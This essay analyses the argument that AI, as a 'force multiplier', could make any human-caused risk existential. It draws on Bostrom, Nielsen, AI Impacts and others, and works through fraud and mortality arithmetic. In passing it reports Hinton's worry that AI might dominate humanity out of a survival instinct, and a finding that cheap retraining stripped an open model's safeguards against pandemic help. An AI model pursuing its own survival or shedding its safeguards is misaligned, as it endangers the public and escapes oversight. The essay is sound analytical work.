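# The "force multiplier" argument about AI: can amplification turn any human-caused risk into an existential one?

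## What it means to call AI a force multiplier

The "force multiplier" argument about artificial intelligence starts from the common observation that AI lets people do more of whatever they were already trying to do. Some of what people do is dangerous, which raises the question of whether enough AI would turn every danger people create into a threat to humanity's survival.

The claim that AI can amplify any human-caused risk into an existential one can be called the limit argument, since it rests on taking the amplification as far as it will go. No founding text states the argument in full, and the complete version is a reconstruction from pieces that writers assert. Its strength depends a lot on what "multiplier", "risk" and "existential" mean.

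### From combat arithmetic to climate policy

"Force multiplier" is a military term that once referred to an actual number. *Constant Multiplication of “Force Multiplier”*, a column by Craig Koerner, a scholar at the US Naval War College, gives two examples. In one, Colonel Trevor Dupuy built a model that predicted the outcome of battles from weaponry, terrain, posture and the difficulty of the mission. Its predictions were repeatedly wrong in the same direction for the same national armies, so Dupuy multiplied each army's combat power by a fixed number to account for training, morale and other factors that a count of weapons leaves out.

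Koerner's other example is the Israeli air war of 1967. The Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal calculated how many missions the Israeli air force could fly. The strikes on Egypt far exceeded that number, so he concluded that American aircraft had flown the rest. But he had assumed that each plane spent about four hours on the ground between missions, and Israeli crews were turning planes round in 15 minutes. If a mission took an hour in the air, the faster turnaround alone would let the same aircraft fly four times as many missions.

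Later definitions left out the number. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02* (2008), defined a force multiplier as a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of a force and so makes success more likely. Koerner complains that, used this way, the phrase means little more than "useful thing". Koerner's targets include a writer who called the addition of Japanese forces a force multiplier for the United States, although extra troops add to a force rather than multiply it.

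Even the loose usage keeps two features of the original. A multiplier needs something to work on, since fast refuelling does nothing for an air force without aircraft, and its user chooses the target. A force multiplier is therefore something that increases the effect of an effort without supplying its aim. An AI program that drafts a swindler's letters fits this definition. So does an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that runs the whole swindle on the swindler's orders, though Koerner might prefer to call the agent an extra soldier.

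An AI that pursued aims of its own would not fit the description of a force multiplier. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, recounts a BBC interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI systems might dominate humanity out of their own survival instinct, with nobody using them as a tool. A person can hold either this worry or the view that AI is a force multiplier without holding the other.

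Climate policy has a related phrase. In 2007, a board of retired admirals and generals called climate change a "threat multiplier" for instability in some of the world's most volatile regions. Their report, *National Security And The Threat of Climate Change*, was published by CNA, a think-tank that the US Defense Department funds. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, led the board and coined the term. Goodman and Baudu explain in *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”* (2023) that the effects of climate change interact with existing threats and can make them worse. Goodman recalled in a Wilson Center interview that the group wanted words that would resonate in defence circles and beyond.

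Calling something a "threat multiplier" can be a modest claim. In *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, the political scientist Josh Busby (2020) points out that people use the phrase to avoid the charge of believing that climate change causes conflict by itself. But he also objects that the phrase doesn't identify which combination of factors to worry about, and that "bad things go together" is a poor guide to policy. The same complaint applies to AI. AI may well multiply threats, but saying so helps very little without specifying which threats, and in combination with what.

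### Risk, and when a risk is existential

BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate* describes a threat multiplier as something that makes the powder keg bigger when conflict sparks. A bigger keg makes the explosion worse. But one could just as easily picture a multiplier that throws off more sparks, which would make an explosion more likely.

The usual definition of risk covers both. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Everyday usage is less consistent, and in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) finds people using "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its cost. To illustrate the last use, Kasirzadeh imagines a medical chatbot with a 1% chance of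 giving incorrect advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, which makes an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation.

Now suppose that something makes this risk ten times as large, so the expected cost is $50,000. The chatbot might now give bad advice to one patient in ten, while each error costs the same as before. Or it might err as rarely as before, but each error costs $5 million. We can't tell which has happened if we know only that the risk has grown tenfold. The difference matters for the limit argument because a harm doesn't become a different kind of harm by becoming more frequent.

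A human-caused risk is a chance of harm from what people do, whether by intent, accident or neglect. Kasirzadeh separates natural sources of catastrophe, such as a supervolcano, from human ones, such as nuclear conflict. Neglect makes this distinction slightly less clear. An earthquake is natural, but if a block of flats collapses in one because the builder skimped on steel, the builder partly caused the collapse, and the limit argument is about that human part.

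A risk must meet a very high standard to count as existential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares the standard definitions. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" reduce its potential. He later specified that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. In plain terms, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential.

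Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes cases in which people survive but lose nearly everything worth having. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small remnant living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed. How much of the future's value must be lost is a matter of choice, and Greaves thinks 90% would be a sensible threshold, though 50% would also be reasonable. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but falls well short of either threshold.

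A catastrophe is an event and a risk is the chance of one, so a risk "becomes existential" when it could realistically lead to an existential catastrophe. The word "realistically" rules out cases like one Greaves imagines, in which helping somebody across the road affects who gets born and, through a long and unpredictable chain of effects, brings about a permanent dictatorship a century later. If such chains counted, every act would already carry an existential risk, and the limit argument would be trivially true even without AI. For the argument to be informative, a person must be able to describe in advance a route from the amplified harm to the catastrophe.

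### What exactly gets multiplied

Koerner dislikes calling longer-range munitions a "force multiplier", among other uses of the term. Extra range is valuable, but it isn't the same as having each unit do more of what it did before, and how much it helps depends on how reliably the weapons hit. The phrase "AI multiplies harm" leaves out the same sort of detail. AI might multiply at least four things: the damage each harmful act does, the number of acts, the number of people able to commit them, and the speed at which events unfold.

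In an invented example, a country has 1,000 swindlers who each commit 20 frauds a year, and each fraud costs the victim $500. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies one of these numbers by ten and leaves the others unchanged.

| What AI multiplies by ten | Swindlers | Frauds each | Loss per fraud | Total loss | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 20 | $500 | $10 million | One year |
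| Damage per act | 1,000 | 20 | $5,000 | $100 million | One year |
| Number of acts | 1,000 | 200 | $500 | $100 million | One year |
| People able to act | 10,000 | 20 | $500 | $100 million | One year |
| Speed of events | 1,000 | 20 | $500 | $10 million | About five weeks |

Three of the rows show the same tenfold rise in total losses, but they describe different problems. When the damage per fraud goes up, the country has as many victims as before, but some of them lose their savings. When each swindler commits more frauds, ten times as many people lose $500, but the worst single fraud is no worse than it was, and the police can still go after the same 1,000 swindlers. When the extra frauds come from 9,000 newcomers, going after the original 1,000 won't stop them.

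Newcomers also matter because a few of them may already want to do great harm and lack only the means. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one. Among 1,000 people with the knowledge, the expected number who would release it is 0.1. Among 100,000, it is ten. If AI spreads the knowledge this way, it is still only a multiplier, because it gives the means to people who already had the aim. *Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a version of this worry, which is that AI might give small groups extreme destructive power or produce the technologies that do.

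Although the total in the speed row doesn't change, speed can still increase the harm by leaving people less time to respond. Suppose banks need six weeks to notice and block a new kind of fraud. At the old pace, the swindlers have taken about $1.15 million by then. At ten times the pace, they have taken the whole $10 million. AI Impacts similarly argues that AI will probably make dangerous technologies arrive sooner, and that a danger is more threatening when people have to face it sooner.

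These effects can compound. If AI doubles the damage per fraud, the number of frauds per swindler and the number of swindlers, total losses rise eightfold.

Benthall's formula for risk helps to place the four. It multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is. More acts and more people able to act both make the hazard likelier. Greater damage per act means that more is exposed, or that what is exposed is more vulnerable. Speed works mainly through vulnerability, by leaving defenders less time. Benthall uses the formula to insist that the virus is the hazard in the usual story about AI and pandemics. AI makes the virus cheaper to design, or brings it forward by some years, but how deadly a virus can be is a question for other sciences. That seems right, and estimating the effect of any multiplier likewise requires knowing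 something about what it multiplies.

### Three claims that sound alike

Rifles are also force multipliers, but nobody argues that they make every human-caused risk existential. People make that argument about AI because it seems to help with nearly everything. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in 1995, identifying three features: the technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity has all three, so critics suspect that the limit argument, if it worked, would have led to the same conclusion about electricity.

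Breadth of use makes it easy to slide between claims of very different strength:

1. AI amplifies human-caused risks.
2. Some of the risks that AI amplifies become existential.
3. Any human-caused risk becomes existential, given enough amplification.

The claim that AI amplifies human-caused risks is empirical, so measurements can count for or against it. Many people accept some form of it. Angela Kellett, for instance, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. Kellett is referring to nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and someone could agree without taking a view on lesser harms such as petty theft. The claim also leaves open how large the amplification is and whether AI helps the people trying to prevent the harm just as much.

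A single good case is enough to show that some amplified risks become existential. If AI made an engineered pandemic substantially more likely, and such a pandemic could destroy humanity's potential, the claim would be true even if every other harm stayed the same.

The limit argument's conclusion, that any human-caused risk would become existential given enough amplification, is far more demanding. It covers fraud, shoplifting and careless driving as well as plagues and bombs, so a single human-caused risk that stays non-existential under any amount of amplification would refute it. Read literally, it means that for each risk, some level of amplification would make it existential. It leaves open whether AI, or anything else, could ever reach that level, so it might be true without giving anyone a reason to worry.

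It doesn't follow from the other two claims, either. A person can believe that AI amplifies both fraud and plagues, and that an amplified plague might end humanity, without believing that even a thousandfold increase in fraud could do so.

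## Versions of the argument and what each says is multiplied

Several published arguments resemble the limit argument, but none includes the claim that AI could make every human-caused risk existential. Most are about how AI worsens particular dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They also differ over what AI multiplies, and showing that AI speeds up discovery takes different evidence from showing that it puts weapons in more hands.

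### Power, whoever holds it

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He considers artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that such systems would confer, whether people or machines end up wielding it. He thinks it is a mistake to focus on whether superintelligence would escape human control, as debates about it often do.

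Nielsen makes the case through scenarios and replies to sceptics. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people.
2. Superintelligent AI could quickly uncover recipes that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.
3. It would also greatly reduce the expertise and resources that a person needs to use one.
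4. Safeguards on individual AI systems won't prevent this for long, because other people will build systems without them.
5. Some people want mass destruction, and many more want power over others.
6. Institutions may not adapt quickly enough to stop a disaster.
7. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, even if it stays under human control.

In this version of the argument, AI mainly multiplies the speed at which people discover dangerous technologies and the number of people able to use them. It would also increase the damage per act, but only if a more destructive method exists for AI to find.

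Nielsen's main illustration is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and one historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its leaders had some of the means to carry out their plan but weren't competent enough to do it. Nielsen worries that AI would increase the "supply of apocalyptic competence", which would make it a force multiplier in the strict sense.

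Nielsen doubts that safeguards would hold, because building a system that understands the world is easier than getting everybody to agree on what it should refuse to reveal. Armed forces, for example, are unlikely to accept a restricted version. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents.

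Nielsen takes most seriously the objection that humanity usually deals with dangers as they come up. For example, governments can control the equipment for making viruses, and companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Nielsen agrees that this approach has mostly worked and expects it to keep working in the short term. But it requires AI to improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and experts can badly misjudge sudden changes. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions can adapt as fast as AI improves, and a few historical examples can't settle it.

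Nielsen also uses "existential risk" loosely. He acknowledges that he includes catastrophes that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, reasoning that these could lead to extinction through war or the collapse of infrastructure. But a disaster that killed 90% of people would still leave about 800 million alive, and it would be existential only if they never recovered, which needs a separate argument.

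Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wrote in sweeping terms in a January 2026 essay that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (covered by SiliconANGLE in *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). But Amodei is much more specific in the passages that Parekh quotes in *AI*, a newsletter post. He says biology is "by far" his biggest worry, because biological attacks could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against. Those reasons don't apply to most other human-caused risks.

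### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks much the same question by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put back a ball it has drawn.

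The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- **Limited policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
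- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

A world with far better policing and governance might survive a black ball, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table restates them in terms of the quantities from the fraud example.

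| Type | Bostrom's example | Route to devastation | What increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": people can make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | A few of the many people with the means use them | People able to act, damage per act |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": the country that attacks first survives | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | Number of highly destructive acts |
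| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the Earth by 15 or 20°C | A great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | Number of acts, damage per act |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter | People go ahead because they don't know about a hidden danger | Damage per act, by accident |

The technology in the "safe first strike" case may be more than a multiplier, because it gives a state a new reason to attack. But the state's underlying aim may still be to protect itself.

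Nielsen's virus and the biological risks Amodei worries about are both Type 1 cases, in which ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

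Some invented figures show how large this trade-off can be. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they had it, and devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker's bomb kills a million people, it takes 1,200 attackers to reach that total, so about 1.2 billion people would need access to a bomb. If a single virus kills 1.2 billion, one attacker is enough, and a million people with access to the virus would be expected to include one.

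The figure of 1.2 billion is about 15% of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade also counts. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he wanted to know what would justify drastic increases in surveillance or global governance, and a lesser disaster might be enough. He uses a separate name, the "x-VWH", for the claim that some technology would by default cause an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave about 6.8 billion survivors, so evidence for the ordinary hypothesis isn't automatically evidence for the existential one.

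Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and argues that people should assess them on their merits before considering AI.

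To show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sands, but the inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they learned the chemistry.

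Nielsen argues that humans might be just as ignorant of some danger on Earth. But the example also shows the limits of amplification. If the planet's sand were silica, its inhabitants could become a million times more intelligent and still never start that fire. AI can speed up the search for a recipe for ruin, but whether one exists depends on physics, biology and the state of the world.

### Dangerous tools

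AI Impacts has published much shorter versions. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call one of them "catastrophic tools":

1. Some technologies other than AI would apparently pose a risk to humanity if people developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies of this kind.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Therefore AI development poses an existential risk to humanity.

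In Nielsen's version, AI multiplies the speed of events and the number of people able to act, while other technologies cause the damage. Amodei warned in a 2023 statement quoted by AI Impacts that AI could "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc".

The premises leave out a step, since a dangerous technology doesn't harm anybody until someone uses it or has an accident with it. Grace and Young raise this objection, noting that it isn't clear that developing a catastrophic technology makes its use highly likely. Nuclear weapons give the objection some support. As Bostrom points out, nobody has used one in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Grace and Young also list the objection that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

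AI Impacts offers several ways to fill the gap. One is that some people want to destroy humanity, or would risk destroying it for the sake of something else. Another is that if AI leads to more very powerful technologies, there are more opportunities for a catastrophic accident. This version multiplies the number of dangerous acts, including acts by people who mean well.

Even with the gap filled, these versions don't specify how much AI adds to the risk, as AI Impacts acknowledges for some of them. If AI doubled the yearly chance of an extinction-level accident from one in a million to two in a million, it would have amplified an existential risk, but the average wait would still be 500,000 years. The argument needs estimates of both the starting risk and the multiplier.

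It is also narrower than the limit argument. Its first premise concerns only *some* technologies, which would already threaten humanity if they existed. Its premises therefore have no bearing on whether AI could turn fraud or careless driving into an existential risk.

### Other people's values

Another argument from Grace and Young doesn't require anybody to want a disaster. They call it "human non-alignment":

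1. People who broadly agree about good outcomes today might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic.
2. AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about futures closer to the ones they would choose.
3. Therefore the result may be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a terrible loss. In Katja Grace's simpler example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy,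 they would probably compete for it.

AI multiplies how much of the world a single decision can change. This is closest to damage per act, except that the people deciding don't see it as damage. Of the arguments on the AI Impacts list, this one is perhaps the most similar in form to the limit argument, because both concern what happens when something harmless at ordinary scale is taken to an extreme. Here, the thing scaled up is people's values, and the harm comes from near-total control over the future. The argument doesn't show that each risk people already create would grow into a catastrophe.

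People with different values may also disagree about what counts as existential. Humanity's potential has to be potential for something desirable, and the utilitarian in the example may think that a universe full of pleasure fulfils it. AI Impacts says people might largely agree after enough reflection, which would make the argument much weaker. It also concedes in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* that the disagreement "isn't a problem of AI", though AI may force people to face it much sooner.

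In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a related worry, that no human would be safe to trust with absolute power over the long term. He writes that AI "amplifies the human safety problem" but might also help solve it by reducing the drift in people's values over time. This is one of six arguments that Ngo sets out without necessarily endorsing any of them.

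One of the six is the source of the vaguest version on the AI Impacts list, "large impacts". Grace and Young give it two premises:

1. The development of AI will affect human society on a very large scale.
2. Effects that large usually make serious risks more likely.

These premises leave open which of the four quantities is multiplied. The impacts could be good or bad, and they could come from more acts, bigger acts or faster change. Grace and Young themselves object that the claim is vague, and that continued electricity production also has large impacts, though people don't consider electricity producers an existential risk.

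Ngo originally drew a much weaker conclusion, that research into how to direct AI's effect on the world could be very valuable because that effect will probably be very large. In the weaker form of the argument, AI would be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and would therefore affect the long-term future. Ngo credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with pointing out that this isn't enough to justify work on AI safety, because people must also have a feasible way to influence the outcome. They may not have had one during the industrial revolution.

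In Ngo's stronger form, AI ends up controlling humanity's future because it is more intelligent than people. This is no longer a force multiplier argument, and AI Impacts treats it separately.

Despite its title, AI Impacts' five-step *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) concludes only, as Ngo does, that advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. That is much easier to defend than a claim about extinction. A new constitution, for example, might have large effects and be well worth influencing without threatening anyone's survival.

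### Threat, vulnerability and consequence together

Kellett's article for the Federation of American Scientists came out of an 18-month project on AI and global security. The fuller reasoning is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report that treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. A threat is somebody with the intention and ability to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, and the consequence is the harm that follows. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

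1. Nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks already exist.
2. Each depends on a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence.
3. AI may increase all three at once, and it links risks that institutions used to manage separately.
4. Therefore AI can make existing global risks worse without creating a new category of risk.

This version covers more of the four quantities than any other. Wider access to dangerous capabilities lets more people act. Faster events leave less time to check a warning or coordinate a response. Greater scale can mean more attacks or more damage from each.

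However, the Federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation. When defenders fix a weakness, attackers adapt, which can move the threat elsewhere. The consequences of one attack can also change people's incentives to launch the next. Multiplying three separate numbers misses these effects, which "interaction" in Kellett's list partly refers to. Interaction could make the total risk larger or smaller than the formula gives.

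The report uses the phrase "very general force multiplier" to describe what one camp in the AI debate believes. According to the Federation, this camp expects sufficiently capable AI to be both a force multiplier and "an extremely capable autonomous actor". Much of the camp's concern about extinction comes from the second idea. The Federation itself doesn't assume that catastrophe is inevitable. Some of its recommendations apply to advanced AI in general, such as better testing and incident reporting, while others concern particular high-risk uses, such as biological design and systems close to nuclear weapons.

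Kellett also uses "existential" broadly. She introduces nuclear weapons as an existential risk because one device could kill "hundreds of thousands, if not millions" of people. That would be an immense catastrophe, but far below the threshold for an existential one. A reader who has the stricter definition in mind could easily think the article claims more than it does.

### "Nearly limitless" damage

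The nearest published relative of the limit argument is a passage from 2016 by Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the organisation planned to make AI risk a priority. He was thinking of "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His argument about misuse has three premises:

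1. Transformative AI could enable or speed up the development of one or more enormously powerful technologies.
2. These could fall into the wrong hands, such as those of authoritarians or terrorists.
3. With enough acceleration and a powerful enough technology, the potential damage is nearly limitless and could be permanent.
4. Therefore it is worth asking what people can do in advance to avoid misuse.

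In Karnofsky's version, AI multiplies the speed at which a technology is developed, and the technology determines how much damage each act does. His phrase "nearly limitless" sounds like the limit argument, but it applies only "if transformative AI causes enough acceleration of a powerful enough technology" and that technology is in the wrong hands.

The word "enough" makes the claim hard to dispute, since a sufficiently powerful weapon can by definition do almost any amount of damage. In the passage, Karnofsky doesn't try to answer the open question of whether such a weapon is possible and whether AI would bring it within reach. Bostrom later asked the same question about black balls.

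Karnofsky didn't need to answer that question, because he was deciding where to direct grants and was explicitly interested in unlikely outcomes with very high stakes. A small chance of enormous damage was reason enough for him to act. He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and expected its effects to be good on the whole. He also wrote that misuse shouldn't dominate people's thinking about AI "any more than for any other powerful technology", and that the risks he described didn't apply to the AI systems of 2016.

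Getting from Karnofsky's claim to the limit argument requires replacing "a powerful enough technology" with "any human-caused risk", which makes the claim far less plausible. Faster research might turn a crude biological weapon into a far deadlier one, but it is hard to see how it could make shoplifting comparably more harmful. Anyone who thinks the damage from shoplifting is also nearly limitless needs an argument that amplification alone would make it so.

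## Whether enough amplification makes any human-caused risk existential

An argument that amplification alone is enough would have to be arithmetical. Any harm, however small, becomes enormous if one multiplies it by a large enough number. The limit argument then goes like this:

1. AI multiplies the harm from any human activity.
2. The multiplier has no upper bound.
3. Any harm greater than zero, times a large enough number, passes the existential threshold.
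4. Therefore AI makes every human-caused risk existential.

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, that more capable AI systems create risks on a larger scale. They illustrate this with a curve in which risk rises with capability until it reaches existential catastrophe, though they don't offer it as a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that we can't directly infer greater danger from more capable AI. They think each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument, because evidence for one step isn't evidence for the rest.

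### More activity without more harm

A force multiplier increases the effect of an effort, but people often cause harm without trying to. A tired courier who hits a cyclist was trying to deliver a parcel. AI might let the courier's firm make ten times as many deliveries, but crashes would increase tenfold only if each delivery stayed as dangerous as before.

Traffic and road deaths don't always rise together. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles between 2011 and 2025, and the number of motorcycles more than tripled as ride-hailing and delivery apps spread. Yet road deaths per head of population fell by 21%. The total number of deaths fell by 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. Deaths fell by 36% in the WHO's European region but rose by 17% in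 its African region.

These figures show that an activity can grow without causing more harm, because the harm per journey can fall. They don't measure the effect of AI, and perhaps deaths would have fallen further without the apps.

Deliberate harms fit the premise better, but the aims of the people who commit them often limit the damage. Partners or relatives committed almost 60% of the intentional killings of women in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. A man who kills his partner usually wants one particular person dead. AI might help more such men succeed, but it wouldn't give them a motive to kill many other people just by making them more capable.

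The premise that AI multiplies the harm from *any* activity is therefore too strong. But suppose for the sake of argument that it's true.

### The factor each harm would need

The amplification a harm would need to kill everyone within a year is the world's population divided by the number of people the harm now kills in a year. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.23 billion for 2025. The WHO counted 1.16 million road deaths that year, so crashes would have to become about 7,100 times as deadly.

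The UN report gives a 2024 homicide rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, so the factor for homicide is 100,000 divided by 5.1, or about 19,600. The terrorism figure of 5,582 deaths in 2025 comes from *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), published by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank rather than an official body.

The table also shows the much smaller factor that would stop population growth, assuming births and all other deaths stay the same. This factor is based on an increase of 69 million people in the year to October 2025, a figure DataReportal's *Digital 2026* takes from UN data.

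| Cause of death | Deaths in a year | Factor that would halt population growth | Factor that would equal the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 60 | 7,100 |
| Homicide | About 420,000 | 165 | 19,600 |
| Terrorism | 5,582 | 12,400 | 1.47 million |

Other reasonable inputs give similar answers. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, about 1% fewer than the UN projection for the same month. *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports 458,000 homicides in 2021, an exceptionally violent year. That count would lower the factor for homicide to about 18,000.

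The deaths needn't all happen in one year, as a defender of the limit argument could point out. Any lasting factor well above 60 for road crashes would eventually reduce the world's population to zero. If crashes became and remained 120 times as deadly, they would kill about 139 million people in the first year, and the population would shrink by about 0.84% a year. It would halve roughly every 80 years and take about 1,700 years to fall to 5,000 people, provided that people kept driving all that time and did nothing to prevent the deaths.

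A large multiplier on a small number can also easily mislead. Terrorism deaths in Western countries rose by 280% in 2025, to a total of 57. If deaths rose by the same proportion every year, they would exceed the world's population in the fifteenth year, but the 2025 increase is no reason to expect that.

The factors are also a poor guide to which harms could become existential. Nobody seems to worry that car crashes will end humanity, though their factor is the smallest. Terrorism has by far the largest, yet a terrorist with an engineered virus is one of the most common figures in published scenarios of AI catastrophe.

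### From "some factor" to "a factor that AI will supply"

The arithmetic does establish that for every harm, *some* amplification factor would be enough to make it existential. The limit argument depends on the much stronger claim that AI will supply a single factor large enough for every harm. Logicians call inferring the second claim from the first a quantifier shift, because it changes the order of "for every" and "there is". Every lock has a key that opens it, but it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. Even if a single factor would be enough for every harm, it wouldn't follow that AI will supply it.

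In symbols, let *hᵢ* be the present harm from activity *i*, and let *T* be the existential threshold. The two claims are:

- For every activity *i*, there is a number *m* such that *m* × *hᵢ* ≥ *T*.
- There is a number *m* that AI will supply, such that *m* × *hᵢ* ≥ *T* for every activity *i*.

For any finite list of harms, the largest factor that any of them needs to become existential is enough for all of them. For the three rows of the table, that factor is 1.47 million. But the existence of such a factor is no reason to expect AI to multiply any harm by that much, or to multiply car crashes by as much as terrorism.

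The premise that the multiplier has no upper bound is meant to close this gap, but it could mean two things. One is that, for any number you name, AI can multiply *some* activity by more than that. For example, AI might speed up some calculations a trillionfold but make burglars only slightly more effective. The other is that AI can multiply *every* activity by more than any number you name. The limit argument needs this second, much stronger reading, and it is hard to see what evidence could support it.

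Even on that reading, the multiplier might take a long time to become large. A multiplier that starts at one and doubles every ten years has no upper bound but would take about 205 years to reach 1.47 million.

Few people who worry about AI would defend an unlimited multiplier. Nielsen accepts that physics, biology and economics would still constrain a superintelligence, but he also argues that anyone who can build one could make a million, each running a thousand times faster. That would be a billionfold increase in thinking, far more than any factor in the table. If a billion times as much thinking meant a billion times as much harm, the limit argument could work without an infinite multiplier.

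### Ceilings on harm

Harm doesn't necessarily grow as fast as capability. Suppose a town contains $50 million worth of goods that thieves could carry off, and they steal $500,000 worth each year. If AI makes the thieves more capable, they can steal more, but each theft leaves less to take.

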